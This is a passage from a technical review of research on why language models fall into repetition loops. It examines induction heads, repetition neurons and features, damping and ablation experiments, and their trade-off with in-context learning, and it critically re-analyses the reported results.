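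Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so log|V| is about 11.9 nats. With a ratio of 0.65 and k = 1, the entropy would have to fall by at least 7.7 nats in one step. But the reported initial entropy in the toxic condition was only 4.8, and entropy cannot be negative. Even with k = 0.1, the entropy would reach zero within seven steps. The lemma therefore cannot hold at every step of a loop that stays toxic for hundreds of steps, which is what the first lemma implies.

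Another weak step is setting ε to at most 1 − τ, which implies that a ratio of 0.65 gives the favoured token a probability of at least 0.65. The definition of the ratio does not guarantee this, because induction heads can have 65% of the total importance while the copied token's logit is still lower than another token's.

The measured entropies were as follows.

| Condition in Qwen2.5-7B | Initial entropy | Decay rate |
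|---|---|---|
| Normal (ratio below 0.5) | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Toxic (ratio of 0.65 or more) | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The researchers gave no units for the decay rate, and it cannot be a steady drop per step, because at 0.3 per step ordinary text would reach zero entropy after about 17 steps. The faster decay in the toxic condition is still to be expected from repetition, since Xu and colleagues had already found that a repeated sentence becomes more probable with each copy. But entropy would fall whichever component favoured the next copy. It should also fall when the model repeats correctly, because after 100 copies of "apple" with 412 still to write, the right next word is obvious.

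### Damping the heads as the output grows

The damping experiment is more informative because it changes the heads' output. At generation step t, Wang and colleagues divided the output of each selected head by

log(t + c)

and left the other heads unchanged. They recommended c = 2. They also tried dividing by t, which they called linear damping, and multiplying by a constant 0.5. The following table shows what remains of a head's output at different steps, taking log as the natural logarithm.

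| Step | Logarithmic, c = 1 | Logarithmic, c = 2 | Logarithmic, c = 10 | Linear | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 510 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

The researchers concluded that c = 1 damps too little and that c = 10 damps enough to impair in-context learning. This is hard to believe for long outputs, because the table shows that the three versions are almost identical by step 100. The choice of c could still matter through its effect on the first few tokens, but the researchers gave no figures for the comparison. With c = 1, the first step amplifies the heads instead of damping them, which contradicts the researchers' theorem that damping never raises the toxicity ratio. The theorem holds only when log(t +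 c) is at least 1.

They tested the three kinds of damping on Qwen2.5-7B with a target of 512 copies and measured perplexity separately on stories, technical writing and dialogue.

| Damping | Copies written (target 512) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ran past the maximum length | 2.21 |
| Logarithmic (c = 2) | 118.9 | 2.25 |
| Linear | 186.7 | 2.27 |
| Constant 0.5 | Ran past the maximum length | 2.31 |

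Wang and colleagues wrote that with damping the model "accurately follows repetition counts up to 512", but their figure of 118.9 copies is 23% of that target. Linear damping came closer, at 36%. Both rules stopped the runaway repetition but left the output far too short.

A model can stop early without counting any better. To end its answer, it has to choose a special end token over another "apple". In the row so far, "apple" has always followed "apple", so an induction head supports another copy and never the end token. Damping the head reduces the lead that the end token has to overcome. These rules set the damping by the step and not by the target, so they would not make the model stop at the right number.

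The comparison with constant damping does not show that the logarithmic shape matters. From step 6 on, the logarithmic rule damps the heads more than the constant 0.5 does, and by step 510 it leaves less than a third as much of their output. A constant of 0.2 might have stopped the repetition too. To separate the effect of shape from that of strength, the researchers would have had to try several constants, including some that damp the heads as much as the logarithmic rule did at the steps where the model stopped.

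### How much the heads matter to continued repetition

The linear damping result is a problem for the theory itself. By step 20, each selected head has 5% of its normal output, yet the model still wrote more than 150 further copies on average, assuming each copy takes one token. For most of that run, the heads that supposedly dominated the output contributed almost nothing to it directly.

The formula that Wang and colleagues used for the effect of damping leads to the same conclusion. If damping multiplies the importance of the selected heads by a factor d, the ratio becomes

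τ′ = dτ / (1 − τ + dτ)

Even if the ratio was as high as 0.95 without damping, it would fall to 0.49 at step 20 of linear damping, when d is 0.05. That is well below the threshold of 0.65. At step 100 it would be 0.16. The model was therefore repeating without "toxicity" for most of the run. Other heads or the feed-forward neurons must have been able to keep the repetition going, at least for a while.

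The stronger damping also didn't produce fewer copies. Linear damping is stronger than logarithmic damping from the second step on, so it should have ended the repetition sooner if these heads drove it, but the model wrote 68 more copies under linear damping. That difference may be noise, because the researchers reported averages without the number of runs or the spread. They also didn't state the decoding rule, although loops are much more common under greedy decoding than under sampling.

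Even so, the runaway repetition ended under two forms of damping and continued without it, which is some evidence that the selected heads help to sustain the repetition. It is unknown how specific the effect is to these heads, because the researchers did not damp an equal number of other heads. Reducing 16 arbitrary heads to a fifth of their output might also disturb the model enough to stop the repetition. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* includes a control of this kind in its ablations, using random heads from outside the 300 that scored highest for induction.

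### The cost to ordinary text

Logarithmic damping raised perplexity by less than 2%, from 2.21 to 2.25, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it hardly affects quality. This is weak evidence because they measured perplexity on text that the model itself generated. Holtzman and colleagues had shown that models give high probability to repetitive text, so low perplexity does not guarantee good writing. Wang and colleagues also report the best setting as c = 10 in the text but c = 2 in the table.

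Stories and dialogues may need little copying from the prompt, so they would not show much of the damage. The researchers reported no measurement of in-context learning, though they acknowledged that damping could weaken it. This is a serious gap because removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied.

The rule is especially likely to harm long outputs because it damps the heads whether or not the text repeats. At token 510 of a summary with no repetition, the heads have only 16% of their normal output, even though the model may need to copy a name from the source. In the toy example with the unusual surname, the model needed a factor of about 0.75 to copy it correctly, and the logarithmic rule with c = 2 is below that from the second step onward. A rule that took effect only when the recent text had started to repeat would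 avoid most of this harm.

### Requested repetition and spontaneous loops

In this task, the prompt asks for repetition, and the researchers supply the first eight copies whenever the target is above eight. The experiment therefore cannot show how a loop starts. The model copies correctly up to the target, then fails to stop. A spontaneous loop, like the repeated university name in the GPT-2 sample, begins without any instruction to repeat and is wrong from the first repeat. A model asked to repeat a word can also stop too early and write unrelated text.

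Wang and colleagues warned that the artificial copying tasks they used to find the heads may not reflect repetition in natural text. Mahaut and Franzon found that different mechanisms can sustain repetition depending on how it arises, so a result from one kind may not apply to the other. The remaining evidence is a correlation in one model, where the heads that matter most for copying have a larger share of the attention heads' influence during requested repetition than during exam questions. Testing whether this extends to spontaneous loops would require letting a model start looping on its own, damping the same 16 heads by a constant factor, and comparing the result with damping 16 others.

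## Neurons and features that respond to repetition

The damping experiments by Wang and colleagues left out the feed-forward neurons, which make up a large part of the network. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui looked for the cause of loops in these neurons. A feed-forward neuron computes one number, its activation, at each token position. The layer multiplies the neuron's fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

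### Finding repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui studied three English models, Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, and one Japanese model, LLM-jp-3-1.8B. The models have about 172,000 to 328,000 neurons each. They sampled the first ten tokens of each text, let the model continue with greedy decoding, and collected 1,000 looping texts per model. A text counted as looping if the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

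They then gave each neuron n a score:

Δ_n = ā_n − a_n

Here a_n is the neuron's mean activation over the 30 tokens before loop onset, and ā_n is its mean over the 30 tokens starting at onset, both averaged across the 1,000 texts. The neurons with the highest scores are the repetition neurons. The first occurrence of the phrase comes before onset, so when the phrase is short, both windows contain many of the same words, and a neuron that responds only to those words gets a low score.

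The score can miss neurons that are active before the loop starts, though, because many of these texts were already close to repetitive before onset. In one, Pythia wrote "I also added a little more garlic powder", then the same sentence with onion powder, oregano and basil in turn, and then kept repeating the basil sentence. A neuron that was already active while the ingredients were still changing would not stand out, even if it helped to start the loop.

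Only a few neurons had very high scores. In Gemma-2B, the activation of the four highest-scoring neurons kept rising as the repetition continued, much as the probability of a repeated sentence rose in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Hiraoka and Inui then looked at where the top 0.5% of neurons were in each model, which was about 1,475 neurons in Gemma-2B. The last layer had the most in all four models, and there was a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. They suggested that the neurons in the middle layers detect a repeating pattern and those in the last layer make the model copy it.

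This division of labour is uncertain. In the larger Gemma-7B, the repetition neurons were mainly in the last layer. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* also disputes it, finding that late neurons mattered far more than middle ones when a model had to recognise patterns in its prompt. In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found signals of repetition as early as the first four layers, in loops they triggered on purpose.

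### Switching the neurons off and on

To test whether the neurons cause loops, Hiraoka and Inui generated another 100 looping texts per model. In each text, they set the repetition neurons to zero from the start of the loop and had the model regenerate the rest. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, more than zeroing the same number of random neurons did. When they scored neurons over a window of 10 or 15 tokens instead of 30, the reduction in Gemma-2B reached 35%. That figure is probably a little optimistic because it is the best of many settings they compared on the same test. The effect was smaller in Gemma-7B.

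In one text, Gemma-2B listed things a reader might love about a home: "The closet? The storage? The garage? The driveway?" It then repeated "The driveway?" until the text ended. With the top 600 repetition neurons set to zero, it wrote "The driveway?" only once, then continued with ordinary sentences about the writer's house.

The experiment kept the neurons off from the start of the second copy to the end of the text, so it shows that they contribute to loops but not whether they matter more for entering a loop or staying in one.

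Zeroing the repetition neurons raised the English models' perplexity on Wikipedia text moderately, but more than zeroing random neurons did. The Japanese model's perplexity rose much more, but Hiraoka and Inui tested it on English text, so the increases can't be fairly compared.

The opposite test used 100 texts per model that did not loop. From the 51st token on, it added 1.0 to the activation of each repetition neuron. Activating more neurons made more texts loop. Activating random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer. Loops therefore seem to be a common result of disturbing a model, so making a model loop by increasing a component's activation is weak evidence that the component causes loops in normal use. Activating many repetition neurons also did general damage. With 500 activated, the perplexity of Gemma-2B passed 100.

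One example from this test helps show the role of attention. Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the activation began mid-sentence. The model finished the sentence, then copied "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable and easy to clean", which it had written before the activation began, and went on to alternate between the two sentences.

The neurons could not have supplied that sentence alone. Adding 1.0 to a neuron's activation adds the same vector whatever the earlier text was, and only attention heads can bring in information about earlier tokens. Most likely, the neurons made the model more likely to copy, while attention heads retrieved the text to be copied. These may have been induction heads, but the example does not show whether they were.

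### Comparing the neurons with attention heads

Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers where repetition neurons occur with the layers where two kinds of attention heads occur. In the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", the next token should be "c". At the last "e", an induction head attends to the "c" that followed an earlier "e", while a self-finding head attends to the earlier "e" itself. They counted a head as either kind if more than half of its attention went to the matching tokens.

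If a self-finding head copied the token it attends to, it would raise the logit of "e", which is the wrong continuation here. Copying that token would be right only in a loop of one repeated token. A self-finding head could still contribute to longer loops by marking the current token as a repeat, which neurons in later layers could respond to. Hiraoka and Inui did not test this.

In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons and induction heads peaked in number in the same two parts of the network, and self-finding heads shared one of those peaks. The match was partial, because induction heads were most numerous in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia and LLaMA, the distributions of repetition neurons and induction heads across layers did not clearly match. Some of the neurons' peaks in earlier layers matched those of self-finding heads instead.

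Layer positions alone cannot show whether induction heads activate repetition neurons. Even heads and neurons in exactly the same layers could be responding to repeated text independently, and a head can affect neurons many layers later because its output stays in the residual stream. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui later proposed that induction heads do activate repetition neurons, but they inferred this from the effect of removing both together, and acknowledged that confirming such roles would require tracing the activations.

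*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) directly tests whether induction heads cause a neuron to respond to repetition. The researchers took 100 tokens of ordinary web text, repeated them once, and recorded a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that became more active during the second copy. When they disabled the model's three strongest induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation during the second copy fell almost to its level during the first. One of the three heads produced most of the effect, and the other two mattered only in combination with it.

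In this case, induction heads do drive a neuron that responds to repetition, but the neuron makes the model less certain during repetition. When the researchers held its activation at the average from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. A neuron like this could get a high score from Hiraoka and Inui's method without promoting loops. Some of their repetition neurons may be of this kind, so the zeroing experiment is better evidence than the score.

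### Repetition features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to look for units that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few of many thousands of directions. Each direction is called a feature. Because few features are active on any one token, researchers can often describe what a feature responds to, such as dates or people's names.

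They worked with GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and searched in two steps:

1. They gave the model eight prompts with repeated words and measured how much each layer favoured the repeated word over an alternative. One prompt contained "Time is always measured in seconds" twice and ended with "Time is always". There the repeated word was "measured" and the alternative was "limited". They kept the two layers with the largest contributions.
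2. In those layers, they turned up one feature at a time, had the model answer questions, and measured the repetition in its answers. The repeat score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the share of the text made up of words that occur more than once. A feature that produced a score of at least 0.4 counted as a repetition feature.

They then turned all the repetition features in a layer up or down together. For comparison, they turned up an equal number of other features. These are the repeat scores on questions that ask for a list, where the models repeated themselves most:

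| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features up | Repetition features up | Repetition features down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

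The increase in the repeat score is largely a result of how the researchers chose the features. They selected those that raised the score when turned up, then turned them up and measured the same score. The decrease from turning the features down is better evidence, because the selection did not guarantee it. But it lacks a control, since they did not report the effect of turning down other features. On factual questions, where there was less repetition to begin with, turning the features down changed little.

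The score is also a rough measure of loops. Common words such as "the" raise it even in normal text, and longer answers give more words a chance to recur. In Llama, greedy decoding scored lower than top-k and nucleus sampling on two of the three question sets, whereas Holtzman and colleagues found more loops with greedy decoding than with sampling.

Most of the features that recurred across question sets concerned names, times and mathematics, and they probably have no special connection to repetition. One Gemma feature responds to phrases about periods of time. When Yao and colleagues amplified it and asked how physics expresses physical quantities, the model answered with a long row of "period", "Period" and "periods", followed by "time", "span" and "duration". Pushing a model hard enough toward one subject can make it repeat that subject's vocabulary, which is different from copying a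 passage the way an induction head does. Another feature, for names of people and places, gave a result closer to copying, in which the model repeated the question several times.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) avoids much of this problem through its method of selecting features. Its researchers collected endless repetition that Qwen3 8B had produced spontaneously, compared feature activations at the first and last occurrence of each repeated token, and kept the features whose activations had risen most. Since the token is the same both times, a feature for names or dates would not be selected just because the loop contained one. The selected features rose sharply around when repetition began and stayed high, but remained near zero in ordinary answers. Turning them down reduced repetition in texts prone to it, and turning them up caused repetition in normal texts.

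The same features were also highly active when a user asked the model to repeat a request and when it copied out the options of a multiple-choice question, although the researchers had expected harmless repetition to involve other features. They decided against training the model to suppress the features because that could also damage useful repetition. Instead, they used the features to generate looping answers and included these in reinforcement learning as examples of what to avoid. In three Qwen3 models, this reduced repetition faster and further than the same training without these examples.

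### What remains for the heads to explain

Hiraoka and Inui attributed roughly 30% of the repetition problem to repetition neurons, based on their best results, and asked what causes the other 70%. Induction heads are an obvious candidate, but their share cannot be found by subtraction because the effects of removing different components may not add up. If a loop needs both a head that finds the earlier text and a neuron that favours copying it, removing either would stop the loop, so each would seem to explain all of it. If two components can each sustain a loop alone, the loop would continue after removing just one, and both would seem irrelevant when tested separately.

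The 30% may therefore include loops that also depend on induction heads, as the kitchen-sink example suggests. The 70% may include loops in which other neurons took over from the ones set to zero. Switching the heads off when the loop begins in comparable texts, while recording the repetition neurons, would help to measure how much the heads contribute and show whether they act through the neurons.

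## What happens when induction heads are switched off

Switching induction heads off might stop a loop, but models also use these heads to learn from examples in a prompt. Researchers have measured the loss of this ability more thoroughly than any reduction in looping. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B, then tested how well the models could still pick up a rule from examples.

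### The cost to learning from examples

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads. About 3% of them have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, and a few reach 0.98. Crosbie and Shutova removed the 1% of heads with the highest scores (about 10), and then the top 3% (about 31), by replacing each head's output with its average over 500 samples of ordinary English. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

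In most of the tasks, the model had to tell sequences that follow a pattern from sequences that do not. In the repetition task, "X H X H" is labelled "Foo" and "Z E W F" is labelled "Bar". In the recursion task, patterned sequences end with the same letter three times, as in "V D D D". In the centre-embedding task, they read the same in both directions, as in "X B V B X". Two more tasks use pairs of words. In the first, "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) is "Foo" and "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession) is "Bar". The labels are meaningless, so the model can learn the rule only from the prompt. Without examples, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

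The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt.

| Task | Full model | Top 1% of heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, first set | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
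| Word pairs, second set | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 97.7 |

Removing about ten induction heads lowered the model's scores on the letter tasks by 24 to 32 points, and removing 31 lowered them almost to the level of guessing. Scores on the word tasks dropped substantially only after the larger ablation, by 30 to 32 points. Removing random heads had much less effect, although removing 3% of heads at random still lowered scores by up to 12 points.

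InternLM2-20B was more robust. Removing its top 3% of heads lowered its accuracy by 15 to 21 points on the letter tasks and 5 to 7 points on the word tasks. But on a harder version of the word tasks, with four labels and 20 examples, its accuracy fell by 36 points on one set and 26 on the other.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested standard language tasks and measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When they removed the top 1% of heads from Llama 3 8B, this benefit fell by 63.8% in the task of separating subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8% when they removed random heads. In SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, it fell by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Hate-speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random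 heads. In the other tasks, the ablation reduced accuracy with examples more than accuracy without them, which suggests that it damaged learning from the prompt more than the model's general ability.

An ablation removes everything a head does, so Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention. They left the heads in place but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. With this block on the top 3% of heads, Llama's accuracy on the repetition task fell to 58.7%, not far above the 51.5% it reached with the heads removed. Most of the damage on this task therefore comes from losing the induction pattern. On the word tasks with ten examples, the block lowered scores by 17 and 18 points, a little over half the drop from removing the heads, so the heads probably contribute to those tasks in other ways too.

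In InternLM2-20B, blocking the induction pattern in 3% of heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 61.2%, while removing those heads reduced it only to 72.5%. A possible reason is that a blocked head moves its attention to other tokens and may pass on misleading information, while a removed head contributes only its average output.

These experiments show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but not that they contribute the most. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, whose activations encode the task that the examples demonstrate. In ablations on 12 models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. How much switching off induction heads harms in-context learning may also depend on the architecture, since *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context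 Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports greater reliance on them in models that copy or reuse blocks of layers.

A model may even learn to do without most of this copying. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) trained models in a way that discouraged it. These models repeated text less accurately than ordinary ones but did better on 13 of 21 tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. This training is little help for stopping loops in an existing model, which already relies on its induction heads.

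### Removing heads when a loop begins

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui measured how switching off induction heads affects repetition loops and how much it impairs in-context learning, both in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the model's 1,024 heads by prefix-matching score and switched off the highest-scoring ones by setting their attention weights to zero.

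Their description of the score is inconsistent, however. They first give the usual definition, but when they explain the calculation, they describe attention to the previous occurrence of the current token, which would pick out self-finding heads rather than induction heads. The second description is probably a slip, because the selected heads behaved much like those in Crosbie and Shutova's tests.

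Their loop test followed Hiraoka and Inui's procedure for neurons, using 100 looping texts and removing the heads from the point where each loop began. Removing the 3% of heads with the highest scores, or 31 heads, sharply reduced the number of texts that looped. Removing random heads also reduced it, but by less. When they removed more than the top 3%, loops became more common again.

The difference between the effects of switching off induction heads and switching off random heads is the best direct evidence so far that induction heads help to sustain ordinary loops. Switching off random heads also reduced the number of looping texts, which is not very surprising. All 100 texts looped to begin with, so the number could only fall, and any disturbance might make the model continue some of them differently.

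Doan, Hiraoka and Inui took the rebound as a sign that only a small group of heads is responsible for loops. That explains why removing more heads would not reduce loops further, but not why loops would become more common again. If the first 31 heads sustain the loops, removing them along with others should still stop the loops. More likely, the larger ablations damaged the model enough to cause repetition in another way. Hiraoka and Inui had seen something similar in earlier work, where activating random neurons made many normal texts loop.

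They also reported no measure of text quality after removing the heads, so a text that stopped looping but turned into nonsense would count as a success. This could plausibly have happened, because they found broken outputs when they removed induction heads in their other tests.

### The measured trade-off

To measure how much removing heads hurts performance, they used nearly the same letter and word tasks as Crosbie and Shutova, but measured recall (the share of inputs the model labels correctly) separately for inputs with and without a pattern. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, after 3% of heads were removed, with ten examples in the prompt. Half the inputs in each task have a pattern, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two recall changes.

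| Task | Pattern inputs | Inputs without a pattern | Overall accuracy | Pattern inputs, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −76.7 | +14.5 | −31 | −2.5 |
| Recursion | −77.1 | +18.7 | −29 | −2.9 |
| Centre-embedding | −75.4 | +37.9 | −19 | −0.2 |
| Word pairs, first set | −53.1 | +3.2 | −25 | −2.5 |
| Word pairs, second set | −63.2 | +18.3 | −22 | −5.1 |

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui's main result is that accuracy on inputs with a pattern fell by 53 to 77 points. They attribute this drop to three heads in parts of their text, but their tables give these figures for 3% of heads. Part of the drop occurred because the model became more likely to answer that an input has no pattern, which also made it right more often on inputs without one. Overall accuracy fell by 19 to 31 points, somewhat less than in Crosbie and Shutova's tests.

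Looking only at pattern inputs also understates the damage from a smaller ablation. In the repetition task, removing the top 1% of heads lowered recall on pattern inputs by only 2.5 points, and Doan, Hiraoka and Inui call the effect modest. But recall on the other inputs fell by 44.4 points. Overall accuracy dropped by about 23 points, which is most of the loss from removing three times as many heads. Crosbie and Shutova also found a large loss from removing 1% of heads, so removing fewer heads does not avoid the trade-off.

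### Removing neurons as well

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui then set 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers to zero, which lowered recall on pattern inputs by 38 to 68 points. When they removed these neurons together with the top 3% of heads, recall fell by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks, and by as much as 96. Removing random neurons and random heads together had almost no effect.

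The joint result only partly supports their view that induction heads activate the neurons. If the neurons responded only to these heads, removing the heads would silence them, and removing the neurons too would make no further difference. The additional loss means either that other components also activate the neurons or that the neurons respond to patterns independently. Many of the remaining 97% of heads could also activate the neurons.

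As a compromise, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui proposed keeping the induction heads and removing 250 repetition neurons from the middle layers instead. This reduced the number of loops and lowered recall by only 1.5 to 7 points on pattern inputs with ten examples. Removing neurons from the last layers cut repetition by up to 40%, but harmed performance much more, as described above.

They tested the compromise on sentiment classification and translation. On SST-2 with five examples, the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.889 for the full model, 0.896 without the middle neurons and 0.857 without the late ones. For translation from Czech, German and Chinese into English, they used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the middle neurons changed BLEU by between −0.8 and +0.2 points, while removing the late ones lowered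 it by 3.6 to 12 points.

The contrast was much weaker in the other two models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 13B. Removing their late neurons changed BLEU by between −0.8 and +2.9 points, so these neurons are not always so important. Removing the middle neurons from Llama 3.1 8B did not make its translations more varied, and the share of distinct word pairs fell very slightly. The translation test therefore shows that the compromise does little harm, but not that it reduces repetition in normal use.

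Even so, the middle neurons look like a better target than induction heads for a permanent change to a model. Removing these neurons barely changed the SST-2 score, whereas removing 1% of heads from the closely related Llama 3 8B eliminated the benefit of examples in the prompt. The loop test is weaker evidence because it used only texts that had already looped, so it could not detect loops that the change might cause in other texts.

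### An ablation that increased repetition

A small independent project on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 144 heads) found the opposite effect. After "The capital of India is", the normal model's most likely next word was "home", but with its induction heads removed it was "India". The altered model's other outputs also seemed more repetitive to the researcher.

The researcher measured local repetition by counting repeated tokens within short windows of text and averaging the result over several window sizes. Removing the top six induction heads raised this measure by 0.31, while removing random other heads lowered it by 0.02. The increase was greatest with three to five heads removed and shrank as more were removed. Removing a single head made no significant difference in most cases. The effect also appeared in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), but it was smaller.

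The researcher also put the original activations back into the altered model, which reversed 96.5% of the increase. This adds little evidence, because restoring what an ablation removed should undo most of its effect. The comparison with random heads is stronger evidence, but it used a small number of prompts on two old models. The researcher called for tests on more prompts and models.

The "India" example suggests one way this can happen. The word "is" first appears at the end of that prompt, so an induction head that relies on an exact match would find nothing to copy. Something else must favour "India", perhaps the same general tendency to reuse words that Yan and colleagues found when they kept a single token constant across random sentences. With the induction heads switched off, this tendency may have had less competition.

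### Why the two results may differ

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui started with texts that were already looping, so they could count escapes from loops but not new loops. The GPT-2 project started with ordinary prompts, where an ablation can create new repetition. Both results could therefore hold for the same model. Induction heads might keep ordinary text specific by bringing in details from earlier in the text, but help sustain a loop once one has formed.

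The two experiments also measured different things, local repetition in GPT-2 Small and loops in Llama. In "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat", six of the eleven words have already occurred, so the sentence would score high on local repetition, but it is not a loop because no phrase occurs twice in a row. The rise in GPT-2 Small could consist largely of repeats like these. The Llama result may miss some repetition, because a text that stops looping exactly but keeps returning to the same few words would no longer count as a loop. Ruling out these problems would require applying both measures to the same outputs.

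Differences between the models may also explain the results. The two ablations covered similar proportions of heads, since six heads are about 4% of GPT-2 Small's total, but the Llama model has more than 60 times as many parameters. The effect was smaller in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small, so the rise in repetition might shrink with model size, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

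Results about induction heads in GPT-2 may not carry over even to other models of about the same size. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the single strongest induction head from each of eight small models and compared the effect on copying with that of removing random heads. Removing the induction head clearly reduced copying more in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models.

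Some of each effect may also come from general damage to the model. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that setting a head's output to zero gives later layers inputs they never received in training. Huang removed each of GPT-2 Small's heads in turn and measured how well the model still copied the last word of a repeated four-word sequence. Of the five heads that mattered most, three were in the first layer, which cannot contain induction heads.

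Removing these five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But it also hurt the model's arithmetic, and in a larger repeat of the test, the difference between the two tasks could have been due to chance. So an ablation can have a large, repeatable effect on copying without being specific to copying. Some first-layer heads also had an unusually large effect in the GPT-2 repetition project. Crosbie and Shutova reduced the risk of general damage by replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. Repeating both repetition experiments that way would show how much of each result comes from damage.

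Huang also found a coding mistake that makes an ablation remove part of every head instead of the whole of one. An attention layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before adding them to the residual stream, and the mistaken code sets a slice of the layer's output to zero after this mixing. The mistaken and correct ablations had almost uncorrelated effects on copying (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. It is therefore worth checking the code first when trying to reproduce the conflicting results.

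Software alone can also produce loops. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B fell into loops in 13% of episodes when run with greedy decoding in a program for intervening on activations, compared with under 1% in the researchers' usual program with the same weights. The rate was the same with and without their ablation, so it did not bias their comparison. But the difference between programs would badly mislead a study that ran the altered model in one and the normal model in the other. Both repetition experiments reduce this risk by including random heads.

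Other heads could also take over from the missing ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured copying in GPT-2 Small by repeating a block of random tokens and recording how much better the model predicted the second copy. Disabling the five heads that behave most clearly like induction heads removed 60.8% of that improvement. Disabling a group of thirty connected heads removed 94.7%, although the additional heads did almost nothing when disabled one at a time. GPT-2 Small therefore probably kept a good part of its ability to copy when only its top six heads were removed.

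Models also compensate immediately for missing parts, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traces perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. Removing a head changes the size of the residual stream vector, and the rescaling can then make the remaining contributions larger. But self-repair was imperfect and noisy in the same experiments. It can better explain why repetition might persist after an ablation than why it might increase.

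Heads that suppress copying could explain an increase in repetition. One such head, in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers, lowers a token's logit when earlier layers predict that token and it already appears in the text. Some heads of this type attend to the same position as an induction head would but suppress the token there, so a ranking based only on prefix matching does not separate them from copying heads. If the top six included one or two suppressors, removing them would make repetition more likely, and removing more copying heads would then reduce it. That would produce the peak at three to five heads. An easy test would be to measure whether each of the six raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

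The Llama result is more relevant to repetition loops because it is based on a count of actual loops in a larger model, with an intervention when a loop starts. The GPT-2 result is a reason not to treat removing induction heads as a general fix for repetition, since removing them may make ordinary text worse.

### Switching the heads off only during a loop

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui measured the benefit of removing induction heads with one intervention and the harm with another. In the loop test, which measured the benefit, they removed the heads only from the point where the loop began, so the model had read its prompt and written the start of the text with all its heads working. In the in-context learning tests, which measured the harm, they kept the heads off the whole time, including while the model read the examples.

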